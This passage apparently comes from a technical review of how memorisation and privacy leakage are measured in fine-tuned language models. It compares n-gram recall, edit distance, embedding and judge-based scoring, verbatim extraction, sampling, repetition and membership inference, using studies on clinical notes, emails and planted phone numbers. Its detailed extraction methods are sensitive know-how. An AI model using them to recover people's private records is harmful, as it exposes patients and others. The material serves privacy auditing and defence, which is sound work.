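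Real errors are not independent, and recall at a long n depends partly on how they are spread. If a 100-token passage has ten wrong tokens, all at the end because the model copied the text and then drifted away from it, 30-gram recall is 61/71 = 0.86. If every tenth token is wrong instead, no correct run is longer than nine tokens, and recall is 0 from n = 10 upward. The formula gives 0.04 at n = 30 in both cases. A model that changes one word in every line can therefore have zero recall at a long n even though it reproduces nearly the whole text.

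The same multiplication explains how a model can memorise a long passage that it will never write out in full. When Cooper and colleagues calibrated their test on books for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, some thresholds for counting a 50-token passage as memorised were as low as 10⁻²⁷ and none was above 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ has a geometric mean probability of 0.38 per token. No feasible amount of sampling would produce all 50 tokens. But if the probability is spread evenly and the prompt contains the preceding text, the model will produce the next four tokens about once in 48 attempts.

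### Counting near-copies

The usual remedy is approximate matching, which tolerates a few differences. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes the common method, which uses the edit distance between the output and the true text. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The output counts as an approximate match if the edit distance divided by the length is below a chosen threshold.

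The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes prompting Google's open Gemma 3 models with 50 tokens of training text and comparing the next 50 with the original. It uses a threshold of 10%, so an approximate match could contain up to five edits. The models reproduced roughly 24 times as much text approximately as exactly. These figures are for pretraining data, not private records, and a detector that the report describes as prone to false alarms found no personal information in any of the memorised outputs. The ratio therefore shows how much exact matching can miss in general text, but it can't be applied to a hospital's notes.

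The ratio also varies widely between models. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on OLMo 2 32B with Wikipedia passages from its training data. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced 0.61% of the 50-token passages exactly and 1.62% with up to five edits, which is less than three times as many. On passages written after the training data ended, the rates stayed near zero even with five edits allowed, so the extra matches at 50 tokens are very unlikely to be chance.

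Greedy decoding may not produce the exact text even when that text is likely. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the most probable continuation from a Llama model was a near-copy with a probability of 0.148, while the exact text had a probability of 0.143. A search found near-copies with a total probability of 0.716, about five times that of the exact text. A user who typed the preceding lines would therefore get Fitzgerald's passage, to within a few tokens, about seven times in ten.

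Cooper and colleagues compared exact and near-exact extraction across the whole novel, counting a passage as extractable if the model had a probability of at least 0.001 of producing it. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages were extractable only if near-copies counted, and the sampling rule made an exact copy impossible for 1,289 of these. The differences were often trivial. In one passage the difference was a space beside a dash, and the model wrote a near-copy with a probability of 0.78.

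Near-copies mattered more for larger models on *Gatsby*, perhaps because those models were trained on several editions of the book. But on a collection of company emails, the exact text's share of the total probability rose steeply with model size. Emails resemble private records more closely than a famous novel does, so exact matching may miss less in private records.

### Where tolerance goes wrong

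A percentage tolerance allows no mismatched words in short texts. Ten per cent of a nine-word sentence is less than one word, so the sentence still has to match exactly.

Templated records have the opposite problem. In a 100-token note, the patient's name might take six tokens and the record number three, with standard wording everywhere else. If the model writes the same note with another person's name and number of the same lengths, the edit distance is at most nine tokens, or 9%. Under the 10% rule, this counts as a successful extraction of the first patient's note, although the output contains nothing that identifies her.

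Identifiers therefore need exact matching, once the auditor has standardised their format. A record number with one wrong digit group is either unassigned or belongs to someone else. Approximate matching suits the surrounding text, where "reports severe pain" and "reported severe pain" disclose the same information.

Short n-grams already tolerate some errors, because each error breaks only a few of them. The pooled 4-, 5- and 6-grams that Slack and Al Moubayed use would give the 20-token passage with one wrong token a score of 33/48 = 0.69, whereas exact matching gives 0. Short n-grams share edit distance's weakness on templates, since most of the matching n-grams may be standard wording.

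### The same fact in new words

A model can also disclose a fact without reproducing the wording at all. For example, Savine's three versions of the nimesulide sentence, from the study of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on about 3,000 drug-safety reports, all disclose the same fact.

Savine scored only the longest matching run, but recall at a fixed n is easy to compute by counting words. The true sentence, "Perinatal vasoconstrictive renal insufficiency associated with maternal nimesulide use", has nine words.

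| Ending of the output | Savine's score | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maternal nimesulide use | 100% | 9/9 | 8/8 | 6/6 | 2/2 |
| maternal nimesulide intake | 85% | 8/9 | 7/8 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| maternal use of nimesulide | 54% | 9/9 | 6/8 | 4/6 | 0/2 |

The reordered sentence scores the same as the exact copy at n = 1 and zero at n = 8. Its scores at n = 2 and n = 4 look reassuringly high, but the matching n-grams all come from the seven words before the drug's name, and none includes the name itself.

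Long n-grams miss more of the leak in another of Savine's examples, the report of two drug reactions whose score fell to 0.2 at higher temperatures. The reaction was serotonin syndrome, and the true text continues "occurring when metoclopramide was coadministered with sertraline or venlafaxine". At temperature 1.0 the model instead attributed it to the coadministration of metoclopramide and "selective serotonin reuptake inhib", where the output stopped. The output names one of the drugs and sertraline's class, but the longest run it shares with the true text is probably just the tokens of the word "metoclopramide". Some of this may come from general medical knowledge, since antidepressants of that class are a well-known cause of serotonin syndrome.

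Edit distance doesn't solve this problem either, because the reordered nimesulide sentence is three word edits from the original, or 30% of its length. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found the same weakness on a much larger scale. They prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn in a chat, collected 100,000 outputs, and looked for the closest match to each in the data used to teach the model to follow instructions. At the usual threshold of 90% string similarity, almost none of the outputs counted as memorised.

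They then compared texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On this measure the model reproduced at least ten times as much. One output was a mathematics problem with the same question, the same answer and nearly the same worked solution as a training example, but with different wrong options. Its string similarity to that example was 0.70 and its embedding similarity was 0.986.

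Whether that counts as a leak depends on what the auditor wants to protect. Barbero and colleagues asked whether a competitor could train a model on the recovered data, and for that purpose a problem with different wrong options is as good as the original. But two discharge summaries for chest pain would probably have very similar embeddings even if they described different patients. The similarity score reflects the subject of the text, while a patient's privacy often depends on a few digits or a surname. Barbero and colleagues also chose their threshold of 0.95 by reading examples, so the tenfold figure would change with a different threshold.

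A more direct approach is to have a person or a language model read the output and decide what it reveals. Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026), in *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, did this for assistants that had a person's profile in the prompt and an instruction limiting how precisely they could describe one detail. For example, if the profile mentioned Brooklyn and the assistant could reveal only the country, "New York City" was a violation. Two language models judged the outputs, and the study compared their judgements with string matching. Searching for the private value itself missed 81.5% of the violations found by one judge. A looser rule, which required more than half of the value's tokens to appear in order, missed 54.0%.

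Part of that gap follows from the definition, since "California" breaks a country-level limit without revealing San Francisco. The judges also agreed with human annotators on the level of detail in only 82% to 87% of outputs. The models were not recalling the private details from training, because those details were in the prompt. The blind spot in the matching does carry over to training data, however, and Fujita and colleagues say it also affects studies that measure memorisation by n-gram similarity.

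String matching misses some kinds of detail more often than others. When models broke a limit on revealing race or ethnicity, the private value appeared word for word in 87% of cases. For places and ages the figure was about 5%, because there are many ways to narrow down a town or an age without stating it. In one violation, a model left out a special-education teacher's job title but wrote that the person designs "individualized education programs".

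*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) reports a much smaller gap. Of 200 labelled outputs from systems in which language models work as agents, 100 disclosed something sensitive, and exact matching caught 88 of those. The matching looked for short units of sensitive content in a standardised form, not long passages, which is probably one reason it missed so few.

Rewording lowers sensitive n-gram recall too. "Ms Okafor came in with pain in her chest" matches only two of the eight sensitive 2-grams in Okafor's record (counting "chest pain" as sensitive), both from the surname, and at n = 4 it matches none. A neighbour who read the sentence would still learn about her chest pain, which the hospital wanted to keep private.

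### A test on 378,035 clinical notes

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) measured both copied text and disclosed diagnoses in the same model. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B for three further epochs on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. The notes still contained names and dates. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), bipolar disorder, HIV or a past abortion.

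The training setup and the data both favour memorisation. The results come from the model after the third epoch, when held-out loss had risen to 0.447 from its low of 0.409 after the first, while training loss kept falling. Memorisation tends to keep growing after held-out loss reaches its lowest point, so stopping earlier would probably have reduced the leak. Patients also had 14 notes each on average, and doctors often copy text from one note into the next.

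Most extraction tests prompt the model with the beginning of a record, which an outsider rarely has. Ronaghi and colleagues instead wrote prompts for six levels of knowledge:

- public facts: age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children;
- the same facts with the patient's name;
- the same with the name and a partial list of medicines;
- appointment details: name, date of birth, date of the latest visit, doctor's name and practice location;
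- appointment details and the main reason for the visit;
- all of that and the doctor's account of the current illness.

A billing clerk, a relative or anyone who saw an appointment reminder might know the appointment details. To keep the diagnosis out of the prompt, the researchers removed medicines that would reveal it and excluded patients whose reason for the visit mentioned it.

The model wrote up to 1,000 tokens per prompt with greedy decoding. Ronaghi and colleagues reported the share of output tokens that lay in a 30-token match with the same patient's training notes, a measure closer to precision than to recall. This share rose from 4.8% with public facts to 85.6% with the most detailed prompt, and the largest jump came with the appointment details. At that level, 95.9% of outputs contained copied text, drawn from 2.81 different notes on average.

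A 30-token minimum did not hide the leak in this model because the model copied whole paragraphs. But copied text alone doesn't show which patients' diagnoses the model revealed, or whether an outsider could have guessed them. So the researchers had GPT-5 read each output and decide whether it attributed the diagnosis to the patient. They summarised the verdicts as AUROC, the probability that a patient with the diagnosis scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

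| Diagnosis | Public facts | Appointment details |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| HIV | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| PTSD | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Anxiety | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Depression | 0.45 | 0.58 |

With 200 patients per diagnosis, the result for depression is indistinguishable from guessing. It is also the least surprising result, since nearly half of the patients in the training notes had depression, and depression comes up often in any family practice.

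These AUROC figures cover only outputs that affirmed or denied the diagnosis. For HIV with appointment details, that was 62 of the 200 outputs. The published figures imply that the model correctly attributed HIV to about 31 of the group's 91 HIV-positive patients, and never to a patient who didn't have it. So an outsider with an appointment reminder would learn nothing about most HIV-positive patients, but could trust any answer the model gave.

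To rule out guessing, Ronaghi and colleagues compared patients in the training notes with similar patients outside them, a form of baseline correction. For each diagnosis they chose 100 patients with it and 100 without it from the training notes, and the same numbers from outside, matching the groups on age, sex and number of notes. With public facts, the average AUROC was the same in and out of training. With appointment details, it was 0.22 higher for patients in the training notes, and the gap was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. The HIV comparison is less reliable because, even after matching, the mix of sexes clearly differed between HIV-positive patients in and out of training.

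Judging by meaning also produced errors, but these mostly overstated leakage. When a person checked 300 of the GPT-5 verdicts, 19 of the 51 that attributed a diagnosis to the patient were wrong, usually because the only evidence was a list of symptoms. The researchers then reviewed by hand every positive verdict on the fine-tuned model's outputs that rested on symptoms alone, and reversed 890 of 1,084. The results above include these corrections.

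The study doesn't report how many of the disclosed diagnoses appeared without a 30-token match, so we can't tell from it how often long n-grams miss disclosures. Its results also come from one model that had not been trained as a chat assistant. That training might suppress long copying, or make the model more likely to answer questions about a patient.

### Boilerplate longer than n

Even with a 30-token minimum, Ronaghi and colleagues' matches included standard wording. With appointment details as the prompt, 36% of the matched tokens were templated text, such as section headings, "last reviewed" lines and lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. In the part of the note that goes through the body system by system, the figure was about 87.5%. They identified this text with pattern rules written for the notes' template. In a hand check of 200 passages, the rules were right about all 100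 labelled templated and 94 of the 100 labelled informative.

Standard passages in medical notes can be longer than any n in common use. Of the copied passages, 45% also occurred in other patients' notes, and these shared passages averaged about 51 words, or more than 50 tokens. About 5% of the copied passages occurred in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. Raising n from 30 to 50 would leave much of this text in the score while removing more of the short identifiers.

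Dropping every passage that several patients share would also remove some sensitive ones. One of the paper's examples is a statement that the patient presents with type 2 diabetes and diabetic neuropathy. The wording is standard and occurs in many notes, but it discloses a diagnosis when it appears in an output about a named person. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore label separately whether each passage is templated and whether it occurs in other patients' notes.

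## N-gram recall compared with verbatim extraction

Exact matching misses near-copies and reworded facts, but researchers still use it as their main test of memorisation, usually in the form of verbatim extraction. The auditor splits a record into a prefix of k tokens and a suffix of L tokens, prompts the model with the prefix, and generates greedily. The suffix counts as memorised only if the output contains it exactly. The extraction rate is

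100 × (number of suffixes reproduced exactly) / (number of records tested).

An auditor can compute the extraction rate and n-gram recall from the same outputs, so running both adds almost no cost.

Studies differ in how much text has to match. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* uses a 50-token prefix and requires the model to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* uses a looser test, in which the model writes 500 tokens and any run of 30 or 50 tokens that also occurs in the rest of the document counts. In its tests, a 13-billion-parameter model trained further on MIMIC-III hospital notes produced a 30-token match for 15.32% of the notes and a 50-token match for 5.41%. A smaller Llama 2 model without that training scored 0.10% and 0.02%. Both lengths clearly separate the two models, but the trained model's rate is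 almost three times as high at 30 tokens as at 50.

Where the auditor splits the record also limits what the test can find. If the prefix of Mariska Okafor's record runs up to "admitted", her name is in the prompt, and the test covers only her symptom and record number. If the prefix is just "Patient", her name is in the suffix, but any patient's name would be a reasonable continuation. Slack and Al Moubayed drew new prefix–suffix pairs at random for each of their ten training runs so that their results didn't depend on one choice of split.

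### Greedy and sampled output

Greedy decoding produces only one output per record. Suppose the correct first token of a suffix has a probability of 0.40, a wrong token has 0.45, and each remaining token of the suffix has a probability of 1 once the first is correct. Greedy decoding never produces the suffix because it always picks the wrong first token. Each sampled output has a 40% chance of containing the suffix, so ten samples include it at least once with a probability of 0.994. This is the main reason repeated sampling finds text that greedy decoding misses, an effect for which Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, cite earlier work by Hayes and colleagues.

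Sampling can also recover less than greedy decoding. If each token of a 20-token suffix is the model's top choice with a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding always reproduces the suffix, while a sampled output does so about once in 27,000 attempts. Noor and colleagues compared the two methods on email addresses and phone numbers that they had planted in training data, and each method did better in some cases. For details that appeared once, ten samples recovered 2.2% from Gemma 2 2B, while greedy decoding recovered 0.8%. For details that appeared 50 times, ten samples recovered 52.9% from Gemma 3 1B, while greedy decoding recovered 61.7%.

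Temperature has little effect when each next token is almost certain. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, changing the temperature and other sampling settings moved one model's 30-token match rate on clinical guidelines by only about 1.2%. The researchers read 400 of that model's copied guideline passages and found the same website disclaimer 192 times. A model trained on a disclaimer that often probably gives each of its tokens a probability close to 1. Savine's drug-reaction report, which changed completely at higher temperatures, had appeared only 16 times.

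Sampling produces more lucky guesses as well as more leaks. Szep and colleagues prompted models with the text before each name in their Munich discharge summaries. With greedy decoding, their smallest Llama model gave one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. With 32 samples per prompt, the fine-tuned model gave 71 matches covering 46 names, but the base model gave 82 matches covering 37. A version fine-tuned under differential privacy (ε = 6) gave no correct names with greedy decoding and 91 matches covering 44 names with sampling. The private model therefore looks perfect under greedy decoding but no better than the ordinary fine-tuned model under sampling. Since the base model gave 82 matches without fine-tuning on the summaries, most of the sampled matches are probably guesses, which differential privacy isn't designed to prevent.

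### Exact copies and partial copies

If an output contains the whole L-token suffix, it contains every n-gram of the suffix, so recall is 1 for every n up to L. At n = L the suffix has only one n-gram, so recall is 1 if extraction succeeds and 0 if it fails. Verbatim extraction is therefore n-gram recall with n set to the length of the suffix, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses as recall at any very long n.

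Perfect n-gram recall doesn't imply an exact copy when n is smaller than the suffix length. For example, the suffix could be "no fever, no cough, no rash" and the output "no cough, no fever, no rash", with each word and comma as one token. The output contains every 2-gram of the suffix, so 2-gram recall is 1, but 3-gram recall is 5/6 and the output fails the extraction test.

An output can also fail the extraction test and still disclose the one detail that matters. Here are three possible continuations of Okafor's record after "admitted":

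| Output | Exact extraction | 4-gram recall | Record number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| with chest pain; record number 44 71 09 | yes | 6/6 | yes |
| with severe chest pain; record number 44 71 09 | no | 5/6 | yes |
| with chest pain; record number 44 71 10 | no | 5/6 | no |

The second output contains her record number and the third contains a number that isn't hers, but both have the same extraction result and 4-gram recall. Telling them apart requires checking the whole sensitive span.

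### N-gram scores as an early warning

Models usually copy parts of a text before they can copy all of it, so n-gram overlap might show during training which records a model is about to memorise. Slack and Al Moubayed tested this idea on eight open models, from Pythia 1.4B to Llama 3 70B, and eleven public datasets, which included film reviews, news articles, medical abstracts and instructions for chatbots. Each run used at most 5,000 examples and eight epochs. They fine-tuned the models both with and without the task instructions in the training text.

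After every epoch they ran the extraction test on the training examples, with prefixes of 12, 16 and 20 tokens and 20-token suffixes, and computed their pooled n-gram score. For each example the model came to memorise, they looked up its n-gram score from the epoch before it was memorised. In most epochs the median of these scores was well above the average score of examples the model never memorised.

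The gap was widest for news summaries and chatbot instructions, and it grew with model size across the four Pythia models. The smallest Pythia model was a partial exception, because its scores fell for examples it memorised in the later epochs. In Llama 3 8B, training more layers lowered partial copying in the first few epochs and raised it later.

They used the result in two ways. One was a stopping rule that ended training when the average n-gram score over the training set passed 20 out of 100. The other was a penalty, which they added to the ordinary training loss:

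penalty = λ × sum over n-grams g of [max(0, p(g) − p₀(g) − τ)]².

Here p(g) is the probability that the model in training gives to the n-gram g, p₀(g) is the probability that the base model gives it, τ is a margin and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.10, an n-gram whose probability rises from 0.01 in the base model to 0.60 in training adds 0.49², or about 0.24, before multiplying by λ. An ordinary phrase that rises from 0.55 to 0.60 adds nothing. The penalty therefore corrects for the baseline, but it requires running the base model alongside the one in training.

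The table shows the percentage of training examples with an exactly reproduced suffix, averaged over the three prefix lengths and over three of the four groups of datasets (it leaves out the classification tasks):

| Model | Untreated | Stopping rule | Loss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.20% | 5.47% | 3.65% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16.00% | 7.20% | 4.80% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.01% | 7.64% | 4.92% |
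| Llama 3 8B | 17.95% | 8.07% | 5.38% |
| Pythia 12B | 21.82% | 9.81% | 6.54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.67% | 11.55% | 7.40% |
| Mean | 18.44% | 8.29% | 5.45% |

On average, task performance was 7.80% below the best result with the stopping rule and 4.95% below with the penalty. Goldfish loss, an existing method that leaves a random selection of tokens out of the training loss, came close to the penalty, with 6.05% memorisation and a performance gap of 5.18%. The paper describes the penalty as reducing memorisation by about 40% compared with the stopping rule, but the reduction calculated from its averages is 34%.

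In this table, the stopping rule left 45% of the untreated figure in all six models, and the penalty left 29% or 30%. Separate training runs on models of such different sizes would normally vary more, and the paper doesn't comment on the regularity.

The early warning is also partly built into the method, because both scores compare the same output with the same suffix. A 20-token suffix with one wrong token in the middle already has an n-gram score of 69 out of 100, so a model that is one token away from an exact copy will almost always score highly. The n-gram score could fail to rise before extraction only if the model went from mostly wrong to entirely right within one epoch. A more independent test would compute the n-gram score on one part of a record and test extraction on another part.

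The comparison also starts from examples that the model did memorise and looks back at their earlier scores. Someone monitoring a training run needs to know how many high-scoring examples go on to become exact copies, which Slack and Al Moubayed don't report.

When used as a stopping rule, the score doesn't need to predict which examples the model will memorise, but an average over the training set can hide a few serious leaks. If a model reproduces 20 of 5,000 records in full, they add only 0.4 points to the average, too little to reach a threshold of 20. The researchers also picked that threshold after trying several, so other data may need a different one. Even with the penalty, a memorisation rate of 5.45% means about 270 exact copies in a set of 5,000 examples.

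All the datasets were public, so the base models may have seen some of the text in pretraining, and the untreated rates may include text that the models could already reproduce before fine-tuning. Private records could therefore give lower rates. But Slack and Al Moubayed also sorted phrases by subject and found that the models memorised medical text, questions and lists of names most often, and financial text, news and reviews least often. They attribute this to templates and repetition, which are at least as common in a hospital's files as in public medical abstracts.

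### Names that appear only in the input

Slack and Al Moubayed tested text that the models were trained to write. Szep and colleagues looked at names that occur only in the training inputs, which the models were not trained to output. They fine-tuned models to classify about 27,600 synthetic financial documents, to extract fields such as the tumour type from 2,041 pathology reports, and to draft follow-up plans from 26,306 discharge summaries. Extraction rose sharply as the prefix before each name grew from 25 to 50 tokens but increased little beyond that, so they used 50.

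Greedy extraction detected little that came from fine-tuning. On the financial documents, the smallest Llama model's extraction rate rose from 10.0% before fine-tuning to 11.3% after. Synthetic documents reuse names like "John Doe", which probably explains the base model's high rate. On the pathology reports, the same model produced no correct names before or after fine-tuning. Of the seven models that Szep and colleagues fine-tuned on the discharge summaries, only two gave more correct names afterwards. Gemma 3 4B went from 12 to 19 and Qwen3 1.7B from 3 to 7.

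Repeated training runs weaken the case further. When the prompt included the first letter of the name, the smallest Llama model rose from 25 matches to 91, but the 91 came from one run. Four other runs with different random seeds gave between 29 and 36 matches. No run produced more than the base model's 15 distinct names.

Fine-tuning clearly raised the probability that the model assigned to the names, so they left a trace despite these low counts. One reason the counts are low is that the researchers had masked names in the follow-up plans, and the models learned to write the mask. After fine-tuning, the number of masks in the outputs rose from 1,788 to 4,507. Neither extraction nor n-gram recall can detect a name that the model has learned to replace with a mask.

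Changing the wording around the prefix had a much larger effect. When Szep and colleagues added an instruction to the same 50 tokens and compared the outputs with every name in the files, the number of distinct names from the fine-tuned model rose from 1,334 to as many as 17,725. They conclude that a plain prefix gives only a lower bound on memorisation. However, the same change raised the count for the base model, which was not trained on the files, from 719 to 17,282, so nearly all of the increase must come from something other than memorisation. The instruction may have led both models to repeat the prompt, including any names in it.

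### What the prompt gives away

Luo and colleagues measure how much of the answer a prompt contains. They take the longest string of characters that the prompt and the private detail share, after standardising the format of both, and divide its length by the length of the detail:

cue overlap = (length of longest shared string) / (length of detail).

Suppose a prompt contains the fax number 555 0143 and the target is the phone number 555 0142. The longest string they share is 555014, so the cue overlap is 6/7, or 0.86. A model that copies the fax number fails the extraction test by one digit. But if the tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, the copy contains four of the phone number's five 3-grams, so 3-gram recall is 0.80 even though nothing has leaked. A model that guesses that the last digit is one lower passes both tests.

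The researchers then computed the extraction rate only over details whose cue overlap was below a threshold. They prompted the models with the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average cue overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. A threshold of 0.5 therefore removes nearly all correct recoveries.

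In another test, the prompts gave a person's name and asked for their email address. Roughly 80% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, most of them made from the person's name. Only three of the addresses the largest model produced this way were also among those it reproduced from the original text. The researchers repeated the tests with details that were not in the training data, and the models "recovered" some of these when the overlap was high.

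An auditor can apply the same control to n-gram recall by removing, before scoring, every n-gram of the suffix that occurs in the prompt. In the fax example, this leaves only the 3-gram 142, which the copied fax number doesn't contain, so recall falls from 0.80 to 0.

Strict cue control can also exclude real leaks. If Okafor's email address consists of her name and the domain of a small clinic, a prompt that includes her name overlaps heavily with the address, and a threshold of 0.5 excludes the address even if the model memorised it from her record. Comparing the result with a reference model's handles this case better.

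### Repeated details

A patient's phone number may occur in dozens of notes. Noor and colleagues measured how such repetition affects extraction by planting 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 other fine-tuning examples. Each planted example trained the model to complete a given text with the address or number. Each detail appeared between 1 and 50 times, always after the same text. The researchers then prompted the model with that text and counted a success if the detail appeared in the greedy output.

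| Copies in training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Training lasted three epochs, so a detail with ten copies passed through the model 30 times. Google pretrained VaultGemma under differential privacy, which protects its pretraining data but not the data from later fine-tuning, so the model reproduced nearly half of the details with 50 copies.

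Each level of repetition used different details, so the groups might have differed in other ways. To check this, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B repeatedly on the same 50 details, changing the number of copies each time. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with 50, so repetition itself was the cause.

The number of copies needed also depends heavily on how the model is fine-tuned. A second experiment used the training settings that gave each model its best task performance. With these settings, extraction from Gemma 3 1B at ten copies was 93.6%, compared with 1.1% in the table. Details that occurred only once were extracted 29.8% of the time, though this figure varied widely between runs. A rule such as "remove anything that appears more than ten times" would therefore work for one fine-tuned model and fail for another with the same base.

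Differential privacy at ε = 5 stopped extraction in these tests, with no successes in 9,600 greedy attempts and none with ten samples per detail. It also greatly reduced some models' performance. Llama's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task with three possible answers, fell from 79% to 47%. Clipping alone, the part of the method that limits each example's influence without adding noise, delayed extraction from Llama and Gemma 2 but raised extraction from Gemma 3 at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

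Repetition mattered much less in the Munich discharge summaries. Szep and colleagues found that how often a name occurred in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. The two studies are compatible, because Noor and colleagues repeated each detail after identical text and trained the model to output it, while the hospital's names occurred in varied sentences that were only part of the model's input. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* also cites a study by Schwarzschild and colleagues in which repetition alone did not explain which secrets a fine-tuned model memorised.

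### Overlap between records

Records can affect each other without being duplicates. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* fine-tuned models for one epoch on a million 128-token sequences from each of six sources. It excluded every sequence that the base model could already reproduce, so any remaining exact copies came from fine-tuning. For Pythia 1.4B, the extraction rate was 0.015% on web text and 4.59% on company emails, about 300 times as high.

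Memorised sequences usually shared far more 8-grams with the rest of the fine-tuning data than other sequences that were about as easy for the base model to learn, judging by the loss before and after one training step. Among the mathematics pages that the model learned fastest, the median count was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others. In one group of chatbot conversations, the medians were about 5,100 and 105.

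The company emails showed the reverse, with medians of about 7,200 for memorised sequences and 14,200 for the others in the comparable group. The researchers suggest that headers and disclaimers give almost every email many shared 8-grams, memorised or not. When they counted 32-grams instead, the memorised emails again had the higher overlap. In templated records, a short n can therefore hide or even reverse the relation between overlap and memorisation.

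Boilerplate is also a problem for verbatim extraction. The text a model copies exactly is disproportionately text that many records share, so a high extraction rate on clinical notes may come mostly from letterheads and consent forms. The filters for n-gram recall, such as testing only suffixes that contain a sensitive span, work here too.

The overlap can be as small as a shared first name. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. At ten points during training, they prompted the model with 25,000 ten-token snippets of unrelated web text and searched the outputs for the addresses.

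Over five runs, 177 addresses could not be extracted right after the model had trained on them, but could be extracted later, after it had trained on other people's addresses. For each one, the researchers went back to the preceding checkpoint, deleted the new training text that contained the name in the address, and trained again. Only 10 of the 177 (6%) could still be extracted. However, some of the others might have stopped being extractable even without the deletion. In a separate test with four such addresses, training on a different random selection of new text made the address extractable in only about 36% of trials. The drop from 36% to 6% is therefore a better estimate of the effect of overlap than the drop from 177 to 10, although four addresses are a small sample.

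Adding more people's data increased the risk for those already in the set. The researchers trained ten models on growing collections of addresses, each containing all the addresses of the one before. Going from half of the addresses to all of them raised the number extracted with sampling from 57 to 283. Part of this increase came from addresses that were in both collections. Extraction from the first tenth of the addresses was more than seven times as high in the last model as in the first. With greedy decoding, the total rose only about in proportion to the number of addresses.

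Borkar and colleagues removed from the training data every address that the model had produced, fine-tuned the base model again on the rest, and ran the same prompts. The new model produced other addresses, and it took four rounds of removal before the prompts produced none. Retraining on the unchanged data also produced some new addresses, but always fewer than retraining after a removal. The addresses that appeared after a removal had already been unusually predictable to the original model, so they had probably been close to extraction from the start.

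A hospital that deletes a patient's notes on request and retrains its model therefore can't rely on the earlier audit for its other patients. It has to run the extraction and n-gram tests again on all the remaining records.

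## N-gram recall compared with membership inference

Verbatim extraction and n-gram recall both depend on the text a model generates. But fine-tuning can make a private record far more probable without making it probable enough for the model to generate it. Membership inference can detect this because it uses the model's probabilities.

### Running the test

Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, ran an early version of the test on fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for 20 epochs on Wikipedia text, on the Penn Treebank (a standard collection of English text) and on company emails. They then classified each text x in five steps:

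1. Compute P_M(x), the probability of x under the fine-tuned model.
2. Compute P_R(x), its probability under a reference model, here GPT-2 before fine-tuning.
3. Divide them: LR(x) = P_R(x) / P_M(x). A small ratio means that fine-tuning made the text much more probable.
4. Compute the ratio for held-out texts and choose a threshold that at most 10% of them fall below.
5. Label x a member of the training set if its ratio is below the threshold.

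The false-positive rate is the share of held-out texts that the test wrongly labels as members, and the true-positive rate is the share of training texts that it correctly labels as members. Mireshghallah and colleagues call the true-positive rate "recall", but it is unrelated to n-gram recall.

At a false-positive rate of 10%, the test identified 19.2% of the Wikipedia training texts when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters, 15% to 17% when they trained only small added modules called adapters, and 81.6% when they trained only the output layer. Random guessing would identify 10%. The true-positive rate also kept rising during a long stretch of training in which the model's performance on held-out text did not change.

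### AUC and the true-positive rate

A false-positive rate of 10% is too high for claims about individuals. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the notes of 1,000 patients, and someone tests 100,000 people, including those 1,000. If the true-positive rate is 20%, the test finds 200 real members and wrongly labels 9,900 other people as members, so only 2% of its positive results are right. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% and the true-positive rate is unchanged, the test wrongly labels 99 people and 67% of its positive results are right. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2, therefore argues that claims about single documents need both the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate and the share of positive results that are correct at a stated proportion of members.

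Many studies report the AUC, the measure that Ronaghi and colleagues used for diagnoses. Here it is the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random held-out text. It needs no threshold, but it can hide a few severe leaks. If a model has completely memorised 10 of 1,000 records and treats the other 990 like unseen text, the AUC is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505,

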